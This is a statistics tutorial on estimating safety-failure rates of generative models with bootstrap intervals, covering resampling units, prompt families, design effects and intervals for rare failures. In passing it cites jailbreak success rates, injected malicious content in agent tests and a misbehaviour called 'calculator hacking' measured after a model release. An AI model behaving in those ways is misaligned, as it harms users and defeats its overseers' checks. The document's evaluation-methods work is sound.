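# Bootstrap estimates of safety-failure rates for generative models when prompts change

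## What a safety-failure rate measures and what resampling adds

A safety evaluation of a generative model estimates how often the model produces harmful output. The evaluator sends the model a set of prompts, a judge marks each response as safe or unsafe, and the share of unsafe responses is the reported failure rate. This rate would be somewhat different with another set of prompts, and might differ if the same prompts were run again, because language models usually generate text partly at random. Statisticians often measure such variation with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples, with replacement, from the existing data and recomputes the result on each one. The method needs no new prompts and very little mathematics. But it measures only variation from random sampling, not how the failure rate would change if users sent different kinds of prompts from the evaluator's.

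### From prompts and labels to a rate

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) describe the parts of such a measurement in *Comparison requires valid measurement*. A system with fixed settings, such as its standing instructions and its temperature (which controls how random its wording is), receives a prompt and returns a response. A judge, which may be a person, a simple classifier or another language model, then labels the response 1 if the scoring rule counts it as unsafe (a failure) and 0 otherwise.

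A measured failure rate depends on the scoring rule. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether stored facts about a user distort a chat assistant's answers. A language model scored each response from 1 to 5 for inappropriate influence, and a score of 3 or more counted as a failure. Across 18 models, the median failure rate was 53% for facts from one part of a user's life leaking into an unrelated question, and 97% for stored beliefs leading the model into unwarranted agreement. With a threshold of 4, the same responses would have given lower or equal rates.

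Behind the observed share lies a quantity that nobody observes. Each prompt x has its own probability of failure, p(x), since the same prompt may produce a refusal on one attempt and harmful instructions on the next. *Beyond the Singular* (2025) models a benchmark in this way, on two levels: first a prompt with some unknown difficulty, then a random response given that prompt. That model concerns correct answers, but it carries over to failures unchanged. The failure rate is then the average of p(x) over the source distribution, meaning the distribution from which the evaluator treats the prompts as drawn:

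failure rate = average of p(x), with x drawn from the source distribution

The safety-failure rate is the chance that a model fails when it responds once to a randomly drawn prompt. The observed share of failures estimates this rate.

The definition specifies one attempt per prompt because the number of attempts changes what the rate measures. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods (ways of getting a model to comply with requests it should refuse). One method had 392 attempts at each prompt, while the other had one. A prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 98% chance of failing at least once in 392 attempts. The two published percentages therefore estimated different quantities, and putting intervals around them would not have made them comparable.

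The source distribution needs the same care, but evaluators often leave it unstated. A search procedure that favoured candidates likely to trigger failures in a few test models produced the *PersistBench* items, and human reviewers then checked them for realism. The 53% is therefore an average over prompts selected with failure in mind, not an estimate of the share of ordinary conversations that go wrong.

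### Standard error, confidence interval and coverage

Take a hypothetical evaluation with 400 prompts and one response to each. The prompts fall into 40 families of 10, a family being a group of prompts that share a template, scenario or source. The judge finds 24 failures, so the observed rate is 6%. The prompts also fall into three categories of request:

| Category | Prompts | Failures | Failure rate |
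|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 4 | 2.0% |
| B | 120 | 8 | 6.7% |
| C | 80 | 12 | 15.0% |
| All | 400 | 24 | 6.0% |

How far might the 6% lie from the underlying rate? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, starts from the supposition that the questions in an evaluation are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of questions. If someone repeated the evaluation many times with fresh draws, the results would scatter, and the standard error is the standard deviation of that scatter. For a share r of failures among n independent prompts, the estimate is

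standard error = √( r(1 − r) / n )

which here gives √(0.06 × 0.94 / 400), or about 1.2 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval runs 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about 3.7% to 8.3%. The formula treats the 400 prompts as independent draws. Prompts from one family tend to fail together, so the true standard error is probably larger.

The "95%" describes the procedure that produced the interval. If a thousand teams each drew their own 400 prompts from the same source distribution and computed an interval, a procedure with 95% coverage would produce about 950 intervals that contain the true failure rate. Any one interval either contains the rate or misses it, and the team that computed it can't tell which. A procedure labeled 95% may have actual coverage of only 85% when samples are small or its assumptions fail.

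### The bootstrap on ten prompts

The thousand teams don't exist, and an evaluator usually has one sample. The bootstrap puts that sample in the place of the source distribution and draws new samples from it. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, advises teachers to let students draw a few by hand first, and ten prompts are enough for the purpose. Number them 1 to 10 and suppose that prompts 3 and 8 failed, an observed rate of 20%. Each resample consists of ten draws, and every number goes back into the hat after it comes out:

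- Prompts 3, 7, 1, 3, 10, 5, 8, 2, 6, 3 contain four failures, because prompt 3 came up three times and prompt 8 once. The rate is 40%.
- Prompts 9, 4, 1, 1, 6, 10, 2, 7, 5, 4 contain no failures at all. The rate is 0%.
- Prompts 8, 2, 5, 9, 8, 6, 1, 4, 10, 7 contain two failures, both of them prompt 8. The rate is 20%.

A computer repeats this resampling about ten thousand times. The standard deviation of the resulting rates is the bootstrap standard error, about 12.6 percentage points here. The range that holds the middle 95% of the rates is the percentile interval, here 0% to 50%. The interval is wide because two failures in ten prompts are weak evidence about the failure rate. It may still be too narrow, since Hesterberg warns that percentile intervals fall well short of their stated coverage in small samples.

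The resamples differ only in how often each of the ten original prompts appears, and none can contain a new prompt. If the ten are unrepresentative of what users ask, every resample is drawn from the same unrepresentative set, and taking more resamples gives no more information about that.

For a plain failure rate over independent prompts, resampling adds very little to the formula √(0.2 × 0.8 / 10), which also gives 12.6 points. Miller considers bootstrapping unnecessary for an ordinary average over many questions, unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. He is right about the ordinary average, but safety evaluations very often fall under his exception, because their prompts come in families and evaluators want averages over the worst cases or rates reweighted to match real traffic. The simple formula fits none of these cases, but an evaluator can handle each in much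 the same way, by resampling the data and recomputing the statistic.

### These prompts, similar prompts and prompts from elsewhere

An evaluator who has found 24 failures in 400 prompts might claim that the model fails on 6% of those prompts, that it fails on about 6% of prompts like them, or that it will fail on about 6% of what users send it. These claims require very different evidence.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) in February 2026. The paper distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all potential questions similar to those. Both terms concern correct answers, but the distinction also applies to failure rates, because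 a failure rate is likewise an average of ones and zeros.

The two quantities differ in which randomness counts. For a claim about these 400 prompts, the prompts are fixed. Only the responses could have come out differently (and the labels, if the judge is itself a language model with some randomness in it). For a claim about similar prompts, the choice of prompts counts as well. Miller writes the variance of the estimated rate as a sum of the two parts:

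variance = (variance of p(x) between prompts + average variance of responses to the same prompt) / n

Two extreme cases show how much the split between prompt variation and response variation can matter. Suppose that 24 of the 400 prompts always make the model fail and the other 376 never do. The failure rate on these prompts is then exactly 6%, with a standard error of zero, and a rerun would give 24 failures again. The rate on similar prompts still has a standard error of 1.2 percentage points, because another draw of 400 might include 15 prompts that always cause failure, or 33. Suppose instead that every prompt has a 6% chance of failure. All of the variation then comes from the responses, a rerun of the same 400 prompts could easily give 18 failures, and the standard error is 1.2 points for both rates. With one response per prompt, the data look the same in both cases.

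Repeated responses can separate the variance due to response sampling from the variance due to the choice of prompts. If the model answers each prompt K times and the evaluator averages the labels, the response variance shrinks by a factor of K, while the prompt variance does not change. Miller works through a case in which the values of p(x) are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two responses per prompt cut the total variance by a third. Adding more responses can cut it by at most two thirds, and reducing it further requires more prompts.

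NIST's *New Report*, a summary of AI 800-3, explains that the usual standard error, the standard deviation of the results divided by √n, gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but overly wide ones for benchmark accuracy. It also notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A developer can therefore learn whether a new version does worse on a fixed set of test prompts, even when the same data don't settle whether its generalized accuracy is lower.

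Drawing whole prompts with replacement imitates choosing a new set of prompts, so a bootstrap over prompts addresses the claim about similar prompts. Careful authors state what their intervals cover. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses 5,000 resamples of 200 prompts and keeps all the responses to a selected prompt together. It states that the interval does not cover judge error or variation between training seeds (repeated training runs from different random starting points). *Beyond Detection* (2026), which tests language models as defenders against AI-generated social engineering, resamples 20 families of scenarios and cautions against reading the intervals as guarantees about deployment.

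"Similar" is vague, though. Miller assumes a larger population of prompts, but in most evaluations nobody drew the prompts at random from any list. The safest reading is that similar prompts are those the same people would have produced if they had continued with the same templates and instructions, and any broader reading needs justification.

### Two kinds of distribution shift

The claim about what users will send concerns a target distribution, the distribution of prompts about which someone wants to draw a conclusion. Distribution shift is any difference between source and target that affects either which prompts occur or how often the model fails on a given kind of prompt. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, illustrate the two with a model that predicts whether people have a job. Trained on data from West Virginia, it was right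 70% of the time there and 61% of the time in Maryland. Maryland might have more people of the kinds the model finds hard to predict, which would be a change in the mix. Or people with the same recorded characteristics might be employed at different rates in the two states, a change in the outcome for a given kind of person. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) calls these covariate shift and outcome shift, and splits the total change in performance into one term for each. For failure rates by category the split is

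change in failure rate = sum of (target share − source share) × source rate + sum of target share × (target rate − source rate)

In the hypothetical evaluation, categories A, B and C make up 50%, 30% and 20% of the prompts. If the shares among real users are 30%, 30% and 40%, and the category rates stay the same, the overall failure rate rises from 6% to 8.6%. If real requests in category C are also better at getting harmful answers, so that the model fails on 25% of them instead of 15%, the overall rate rises to 12.6%. The formula attributes 2.6 points of the 6.6-point increase to the mix and 4.0 to the changed rate in category C. Changing the rate first and the mix second would attribute 2.0 points to the rate and 4.6 to the mix, so the split depends partly on the order of the steps. The interval computed earlier, 3.7% to 8.3%, was calculated correctly but contains neither 8.6% nor 12.6%.

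Test suites rarely match the mix of prompts in real use, and many aren't designed to. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate in a rare category of harm leads to far fewer failures in deployment than a 1% failure rate in a common one. A benchmark that gives both categories an equal share of prompts doesn't show this difference.

A changed failure rate within a category is harder to anticipate. With the model, settings and judge fixed, an exact input has the same failure probability wherever it comes from. But category C covers many different inputs, so its rate can change when the inputs do. The evaluator's prompts may be single blunt questions, while users may make the same request after twenty turns of conversation. The rate can also change if the deployed system has different instructions or tools from the tested one. Some requests may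 also fall outside all three categories. Cai and colleagues compare outcomes only over cases common to source and target, because a kind of prompt absent from the evaluation has no source rate to compare with.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, offer rare evidence on how large the two effects are in practice. The OpenAI researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, removed the last response, and had the new model write it instead. They then compared the predicted rates of misbehaviour with the rates after release. For GPT-5.4, the largest error was for a behaviour they call calculator hacking, which they predicted at 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found at 35.2. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the live one, such as tools that behaved differently.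 If the environments had matched perfectly, changes in the conversations themselves would still have caused errors of up to a factor of about 2.5. Resampling the simulated conversations couldn't have exposed the mismatch between environments, because they all came from the same simulation.

This is one company's traffic from one model release to the next, so the mix of conversations had little time to change. Prompts chosen for their difficulty differ much more from ordinary use. Williams and colleagues compared their simulation with an OpenAI test set of production prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. For kinds of disallowed content whose real frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the difficult prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, which is close to chance, while the simulation predicted it 92% of the time.

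Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, lists three requirements for an inference from test to deployment: a large enough sample, test inputs that represent deployment, and robustness that extends beyond the particular prompts in the test. Adding more prompts of the same sort meets only the first. With 40,000 prompts instead of 400, the hypothetical interval would shrink to about a tenth of its width but stay around 6%, regardless of how often the model failed for its users. If only the mix of categories differs and the evaluator knows the target shares, reweighting the category rates corrects the estimate. If the failure rate within a category changes, the evaluator needs responses from the target setting or an assumption about how far the rate could have moved.

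## Choosing the resampling unit and computing the interval

Drawing single prompts was right in the ten-prompt example because nothing linked them. In real prompt sets, several prompts may share a template, and the model may have answered each prompt more than once. The evaluator therefore has to choose a resampling unit, the item that each draw takes whole: a response, a prompt with all its responses, or a family of prompts. This choice matters much more than the other bootstrap settings, and in the 400-prompt evaluation it can widen the interval by two thirds.

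### The procedure

Suppose that the data contain N units.

1. Mark every label with the unit it belongs to, so that the labels of one unit stay together.
2. Draw N units at random, with replacement. A unit that comes up twice counts twice, with all its labels.
3. Compute the failure rate of this resample exactly as for the original data.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 B times and keep the B rates.
5. Sort the rates and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% interval. With B = 10,000 these are roughly the 250th and the 9,750th value.

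If the units differ in size, the number of prompts varies between resamples, so step 3 divides by the number of prompts in each resample. If the original rate weights every family equally, the resampled rates must do the same.

The number of resamples, B, affects only how precisely the two percentiles are estimated. *A DualPI2 Module for Mahimahi* (2026), a computer-networking paper, notes that this simulation error shrinks with the square root of B, and uses 2,000 resamples. When the resampled rates are roughly normal, the simulation error of each endpoint is about 8% of the standard error with 1,000 resamples and 3% with 10,000. *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, found that some of its intervals stayed the same when B rose from 500 to 2,500. Computing 10,000 resamples of a failure rate takes seconds because the model doesn't have to generate new responses.

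### Percentile and BCa intervals

With single prompts as units, the percentile interval for the 400-prompt evaluation runs from 15 to 34 failures, or 3.75% to 8.5%. The formula in the previous section gave almost the same interval, 3.7% to 8.3%.

Percentile endpoints are slightly off when the distribution of the statistic is skewed, or when its spread depends on the true value. Both happen with low failure rates. The count of failures scatters more when the true rate is 8% than when it is 4%, for instance. The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which the statistician Bradley Efron introduced in 1987, uses the same resamples but reads off different percentiles. It needs two numbers:

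- The bias correction z₀ comes from the share of resampled rates that lie below the observed rate, converted to a position on the standard normal curve. If exactly half lie below, z₀ is zero.
- The acceleration a measures how the spread changes with the rate. The computer leaves out each unit in turn, recomputes the rate, and calculates a from the skewness of the results.

The percentile to read off is then

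Φ( z₀ + (z₀ + z) / (1 − a(z₀ + z)) )

where Φ turns a position on the normal curve into a probability, and z is −1.96 for the lower end and 1.96 for the upper. In the example z₀ and a are both about 0.03 (counting resamples that tie with the observed rate as half below it). The formula selects the 3.7th and 98.4th percentiles, and the interval becomes 4.0% to 8.75%. Each end has moved by one failure in 400.

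How much BCa improves on the percentile interval depends on the statistic. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (Mitra, 2026) tested both intervals on 1,000 artificial datasets with moderately skewed continuous scores. With 50 scores per dataset, percentile intervals covered the true mean 91.2% of the time and BCa intervals 94.3%. With 1,000 scores, coverage differed by half a percentage point, which is within simulation noise. In a 2026 simulation, engineers at Indeed, a job-search company, saw no measurable gain from BCa for plain accuracy and a gain of 0.2 to 0.5 points for a more complicated measure of agreement. They also warn that BCa estimates its corrections from the same data, so the corrections are noisiest in small, skewed samples, where they matter most.

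For an ordinary failure rate with a few dozen failures, either interval will do, though neither method corrects for a wrong choice of resampling unit. BCa is worth the extra step for skewed statistics, such as averages over the worst cases. If the units are families, the calculation of BCa's acceleration constant *a* must also leave out whole families.

### Response, prompt or family

The bootstrap draws units independently and with equal probability. This imitates the original data collection only if the units were independent draws from the source distribution. To choose a unit, the evaluator can imagine the same team building the test set again and ask what they would draw independently. If they would write 400 unrelated prompts, the unit is the prompt, but if they would invent 40 new scenarios and write ten variants of each, the unit is the family of ten variants.

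| Unit | What stays together | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Response | One label | The claim concerns these fixed prompts, and the model answered each several times |
| Prompt | All responses to the prompt | The prompts arose independently of each other |
| Family | All prompts from one template, scenario or source, with their responses | The prompts arose in groups |

In the first row, the prompts are fixed, so the evaluator keeps all of them in every resample and redraws only the responses within each prompt. With k responses per prompt, this captures only (k − 1)/k of the response variance, or 80% when k = 5. Multiplying the variance estimate by k/(k − 1) corrects this.

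Groups may also be nested. If several scenarios were written from each policy document and several prompts from each scenario, the document is the safer unit to resample, provided there are enough documents.

Choosing the unit is harder in a crossed design, where each prompt belongs to two families. For example, a safety test set might combine ten jailbreak templates with 40 harmful requests to make 400 prompts. If the claim concerns only these ten templates, the unit is the request, and each drawn request includes all ten versions. If the templates and requests are both samples from longer lists, resampling only one of them misses variation from the other. A common approximation adds the variance from resampling templates to the variance from resampling requests, then subtracts the variance from resampling single prompts, because the sum counts it twice.

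Evaluation software may not offer any of this. Mitra's framework computes a bootstrap interval for every metric, but he acknowledges that its significance tests assume independent examples and that it has no clustered tests yet. An evaluator using such a tool should check which unit it resamples. The test set also needs a column recording each prompt's family, which is much easier to add while writing the prompts than afterwards.

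### The design effect

The cost of grouping follows from a short calculation. A single label has variance r(1 − r), where r is the failure rate. Suppose that n prompts come in families of m prompts each, and that any two labels in the same family have correlation ρ (rho). If ρ is 0, prompts in a family agree no more than other prompts do. If ρ is 1, a family always fails or passes as a block. The number of failures in one family has variance

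m r(1 − r) + m(m − 1) ρ r(1 − r)

The first part comes from the m labels and the second from the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of labels. Adding up the n/m families and dividing by n² gives the variance of the observed failure rate:

variance = [r(1 − r) / n] × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

The factor 1 + (m − 1)ρ is the design effect. Dividing n by it gives the effective sample size, the number of independent prompts that would give the same precision. For the 400 prompts in families of ten, the results are:

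| ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 400 | 3.7% to 8.3% |
| 0.05 | 1.45 | 276 | 3.2% to 8.8% |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 143 | 2.1% to 9.9% |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 73 | 0.5% to 11.5% |

At a correlation (ρ) of 0.2, a prompt fails about 25% of the time when another prompt from the same family has failed, compared with 6% for a prompt picked at random. For example, ρ would be about 0.2 if the 24 failures fell in only 11 of the 40 families, with five failures in each of two families, three in each of two, two in one and one in each of six.

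The evaluator can run the bootstrap without estimating ρ, because drawing whole families keeps each family's failures together and so gives the resampled rates the right spread. For the pattern above, the percentile interval is about 2.5% to 10.3%. It lies a little higher than the interval in the table because the counts per family are skewed.

Miller brought the corresponding formula, the clustered standard error, from the social sciences into the evaluation of language models. He points out that related questions break an assumption of the ordinary standard error, and of an ordinary bootstrap too. For a failure rate, his formula amounts to taking the number of failures in each family, subtracting the number expected at the overall rate, squaring the differences and adding them up:

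standard error = √( sum over families of (failures − expected failures)² ) / n

In the example, the expected number of failures is 0.6 per family, the squared deviations from it add up to 63.6, and the standard error is 1.99 percentage points. The formula for independent prompts gave 1.19 percentage points.

Miller also compared clustered and ordinary standard errors on real benchmarks with Anthropic's models. The clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but only 1.10 times on RACE-H, another reading test. On MGSM, which has each mathematics question in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, which corresponds to a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. These benchmarks score correct answers, and ten translations of one question may be more alike than ten prompts from one jailbreak scenario, but the results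 still suggest that a ρ of 0.2 is not an extreme assumption.

### Several responses to each prompt

Repeated responses are another kind of grouping, with the prompt as the family and its k responses as the members. As the previous section explained, the variance of a label has a part between prompts and a part within them. With n prompts and k responses to each,

variance = between / n + within / (nk)

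Suppose that in the 400-prompt evaluation the variance between prompts is 0.0264 and the variance within prompts is 0.03, which add up to the total of 0.06 × 0.94 = 0.0564. If we ignore families, five responses per prompt give the estimated failure rate a variance of 0.000066 + 0.000015 and a standard error of 0.90 percentage points. An analyst who treated the 2,000 responses as independent would get a standard error of 0.53 percentage points, which would be correct for 2,000 different prompts with one response each. The analyst's 95% interval would run from 5.0% to 7.0% instead of from 4.2% to 7.8%.

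Even unlimited responses couldn't bring the standard error below 0.81 points here. The best number of responses depends on what prompts cost. If c is the cost of a new prompt divided by the cost of generating and judging one response, the most precise estimate for a given budget comes from about

k = √( c × within / between )

With c = 20, this is about five responses per prompt. If a new prompt costs no more than a response, one response per prompt is best. Indeed's engineers suggest starting with three or five and using the results to estimate the two variances.

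To compute the interval, the evaluator resamples prompts, keeping all of each prompt's responses with it. This accounts for the randomness of the responses because each prompt's average over its k labels already includes it. The variance of these averages across prompts is between + within/k, and dividing it by n gives the formula above.

Resampling both levels, first prompts and then responses within each chosen prompt, counts the randomness of the responses a second time. The surplus variance is

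within × (k − 1) / (nk²)

In the example this raises the standard error from 0.90 to 0.96 points, so a nominal 95% interval would cover about 96%. The surplus is worse when most of the variance lies within prompts. Indeed's simulation has such a case. It used an artificial classifier with a true accuracy of 70% and compared five schemes over 2,000 trials, with 5,000 resamples in each. For 200 inputs the results were as follows, with five responses to each input in every scheme except the first:

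| Scheme | What a resample contains | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One response | Inputs with their only response | 96.0% | 12.7 points |
| Single draw | Inputs, with one of the five responses picked at random | 100.0% | 12.7 points |
| Cluster | Inputs with all five responses | 95.2% | 5.9 points |
| Two-level | Inputs, with five responses redrawn for each | 98.9% | 7.8 points |
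| Majority label | Inputs with the most common of the five labels | 0.0% | 8.9 points |

The correlation between responses to the same input was about 0.025 in this simulation. For that value, the surplus formula predicts two-level intervals 1.31 times as wide as cluster intervals, which matches the simulated ratio. The size of the excess is particular to this setting. In the 400-prompt example, where the correlation is 0.47, the two-level interval is only 7% too wide.

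The single-draw scheme fails because it describes the uncertainty of an estimate from one response per prompt, while the actual estimate averages five. The majority label also fails, because it changes the quantity being estimated. If a model fails 6% of the time on every prompt, a majority of three responses would fail on only 1% of prompts, and the resulting interval would not measure uncertainty in the 6% failure rate.

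Other researchers resample both levels. *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* (2026) draws questions first and then 16 recorded reasoning attempts for each. *Quantifying Performance Changes with Effect Size Confidence Intervals* (2020), which is about measuring software speed, calls resampling at every level a common default that seems to work at least as well as the alternatives. For a failure rate over many prompts, the algebra supports resampling only the prompts. With very few units at the top level, bootstrap intervals are too narrow, and the extra width from resampling both levels may partly offset this.

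### Stratifying by category

Request categories are usually strata rather than families to resample. An evaluator who decides in advance to write 200 prompts for category A, 120 for B and 80 for C would use the same counts if the evaluation were repeated. A stratified bootstrap therefore draws 200 units from A, 120 from B and 80 from C in every resample, which removes the variation that would come from changes in the category mix. If the evaluator instead drew the 400 prompts at random from a log and categorized them afterwards, the counts would vary in a new sample, so the resamples should let them vary too.

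In the example, stratifying lowers the standard error of the overall rate only slightly, from 1.19 to 1.16 points. The gain is larger when categories differ sharply in their failure rates. If the prompts also come in families, the evaluator draws whole families within each category. Category C would then have only eight families, so its own interval would be unreliable.

Keeping the categories fixed also limits the claim to those categories. *PaintBench* (2026), a benchmark for image editing, resamples problems within each task but keeps the list of tasks fixed. As the paper explains, its intervals therefore show how the average would shift with different problems, not with different tasks. The same applies to averages over several safety benchmarks. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) reports the average attack success rate over eight jailbreak benchmarks,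 in most of which an attack succeeds if any of five responses complies. Resampling prompts within each benchmark and recomputing the average each time gives an interval for these eight benchmarks. A claim about jailbreak benchmarks in general would require resampling the benchmarks themselves, and eight is a very small sample.

### When there are few families

A bootstrap over F families tends to give intervals that are too narrow when F is small. It understates the variance by a factor of (F − 1)/F. Its endpoints also lie about 1.96 bootstrap standard errors from the estimate, whereas the t distribution gives a multiplier of 2.20 for 12 families. If the family results are roughly normal, these two shortfalls alone reduce the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 91% with 12 families, 93% with 20 and 94% with 40.

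*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents' self-restraint in analytical tasks, has only 15 cases and simulates the problem for data like its own. Percentile intervals covered the true value 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15, close to the predicted coverage. Intervals based on the clustered standard error and the t distribution covered it 93% to 95% of the time. In the 400-prompt example, such an interval runs from about 1.9% to 10.1%. A similar adjustment would make sense for *RideWay*, which resamples 14 tasks for its leaderboard, and *Beyond Detection*, which resamples 20 families of scenarios.

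Skewed results can be worse than this calculation suggests. Suppose that one in 20 of the templates a team might have written makes the model fail every time. A test set with 15 families will contain no such template 46% of the time, and then no resample can contain one either. The team needs more templates to reduce this risk, because using a t interval, increasing B, or writing ten more variants of each existing template doesn't help.

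A larger resampling unit is safer against hidden dependence but leaves fewer units. A sensible check is to compute the interval once with prompts as the unit and once with families. If the standard error is clearly larger with families, the evaluator should keep families as the unit and use the t interval. If it barely changes and there are only a dozen families, that is weak evidence of independence, because the family-level estimate of the standard error is itself very noisy.

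### What safety studies in 2026 resampled

In *AGENTS4D*, Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2026) tested agents that work with files, web pages and tools. They turned 76 ordinary office tasks into 328 cases by adding malicious content, and ran each case once with each of 20 combinations of language model and agent software. Of the 6,560 runs, 68.0% triggered a signal of unsafe behaviour. Because cases from the same task are related, the researchers resampled the 76 tasks 5,000 times, keeping all the runs from each task drawn.

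The choice of resampling unit greatly affects the standard error here. If all 6,560 runs were independent, the standard error would be about 0.6 percentage points. If all runs from a task agreed, there would be only 76 independent results, and the standard error would be more than 5 percentage points. Zhou and colleagues weight each case equally, so tasks with many cases count for more, and they check the results by weighting each task equally.

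The intervals include random variation between repeated runs, although they are described as reflecting only the choice of tasks, because that variation is already part of the observed differences between tasks. With only one run per case, however, it is impossible to tell how much of the intervals' width it accounts for.

The restoration test in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* uses the prompt as its unit. This matches the paper's definition of the unsafe rate, which averages the responses to each prompt and then averages over prompts. For a separate audit with one response per prompt, the same researchers used a standard formula for proportions, which also assumes the prompts are independent.

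In *PersistBench*, Pulipaka and colleagues resample the prompt entries 1,000 times, keeping the responses to each entry together and assuming that the entries are independent. For the two kinds of safety failure, an entry counts as failed if any of three responses fails, so each entry contributes a single 0 or 1. The resulting intervals match those from the simple formula for a proportion. For Claude Opus 4.5, the failure rate for leakage between unrelated parts of a user's life is 18.0% (interval 12.5% to 23.0%).

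The assumption that the entries are independent is doubtful because they came from a search that started with a set of themes and repeatedly varied earlier candidates. The team removed near-duplicates with an automatic similarity check, but two entries can be worded differently and still share a theme. If each theme had produced four entries with a correlation of 0.2, the design effect would be 1.6 and the intervals should be about a quarter wider. Resampling the starting themes would show whether the published intervals are too narrow.

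## When failures are few or absent

The 400-prompt evaluation had 24 failures, but a model with good safety training may fail on only two prompts, or on none. The ordinary bootstrap is then unreliable because it can only reuse the failures in the sample.

### Why the interval collapses

If no prompt failed, no resample can contain a failure, so every resampled rate is zero and the percentile interval is [0, 0]. Taken literally, this interval means that the model certainly never fails. Drawing more resamples, resampling whole prompt families, or applying the BCa correction does not change the interval, since every percentile of a list of zeros is zero. The normal formula also gives [0, 0], because its standard error is zero.

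The probability that a model with failure rate p produces no failures on n independent prompts is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 0.5% and 100 prompts, this is 0.995^100, or 61%. So 61% of such evaluations produce the bootstrap interval [0, 0], which misses the true rate, and the coverage of a nominal 95% interval can't exceed 39%.

Percentile intervals are still unreliable with only one or two failures. A single failure among several hundred prompts gives an interval from 0 to 3/n, which is too low if the sample happened to contain unusually few failures. For rare failures in a large independent sample, coverage is about 80% when the expected number of failures is just above 3, 87% when it is just above 5, and 93% when it is just above 10.

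### Four intervals that avoid the collapse

The Clopper–Pearson interval, also called the exact interval, contains every failure rate under which the observed count would not be surprisingly low or high. At its upper end, the probability of a count this low or lower is 2.5%, and at its lower end, the probability of a count this high or higher is 2.5%. For independent prompts, its coverage is at least 95% at every true rate and sample size. The coverage is usually higher than 95%, so the interval is somewhat wide.

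With no failures, the calculation takes one line. An evaluator who wants only an upper bound can put the full 5% on that side and solve (1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Zero failures in 400 independent prompts therefore bound the failure rate at about 0.75%. The two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% on the upper side, so it ends higher, at about 3.7/n or 0.92%. The evaluator should choose between the two before seeing the results. Someone who switches to the one-sided bound only when no failures turn up can guarantee just 92.5% coverage.

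The Wilson interval is an approximation based on the normal curve, but it computes the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. With k failures and z = 1.96, its ends are

[ k + z²/2 ± z √( k(n − k)/n + z²/4 ) ] / (n + z²)

The interval is centred on the failure rate calculated after adding about two failures and two passes to the data, so it still has some width when no failures are observed.

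A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution that describes which failure rates seemed plausible before the evaluation. If all rates from 0 to 1 seemed equally likely, the distribution after k failures in n prompts is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval is its middle 95%. The prior can matter a good deal when there are no failures. A Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%, lowers the one-sided bound for 400 clean prompts from 0.74% to 0.60%, as if the evaluator had run another 98 prompts without a failure.

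In *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance*, Anglin (2026) proposes modifying the bootstrap by adding one invented failure and one invented pass to the n observations. The evaluator then draws resamples of size n + 2 and takes the percentiles as usual. Some resamples then contain failures even if the data had none.

The table compares two-sided 95% intervals for an evaluation with no failures, for category A of the hypothetical evaluation (4 failures in 200 prompts), and for all 400 prompts in that evaluation. The intervals assume that prompts are independent.

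| Method | 0 of 400 | 4 of 200 | 24 of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal formula | 0% to 0% | 0.1% to 3.9% | 3.7% to 8.3% |
| Percentile bootstrap | 0% to 0% | 0.5% to 4.0% | 3.8% to 8.5% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0% to 0.92% | 0.5% to 5.0% | 3.9% to 8.8% |
| Wilson | 0% to 0.95% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| Bayesian, even prior | 0.01% to 0.92% | 0.8% to 5.0% | 4.1% to 8.8% |
| Bootstrap with added counts | 0% to 0.75% | 0.5% to 5.0% | 4.0% to 8.7% |

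With 24 failures, the choice of interval method hardly matters. With four, the normal formula and the ordinary bootstrap give an upper limit about a percentage point too low, which matters because safety claims usually depend on that limit.

### How the intervals perform in simulations

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested most of these methods on artificial data in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the normal formula.) They drew 100 true success rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for a total of 80,000 datasets. Each bootstrap interval used 10,000 resamples.

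The normal and bootstrap intervals covered the true rate too rarely. Even with 100 questions, 95% normal intervals covered it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals came close to their nominal coverage even at small sample sizes, while the Clopper–Pearson intervals exceeded theirs.

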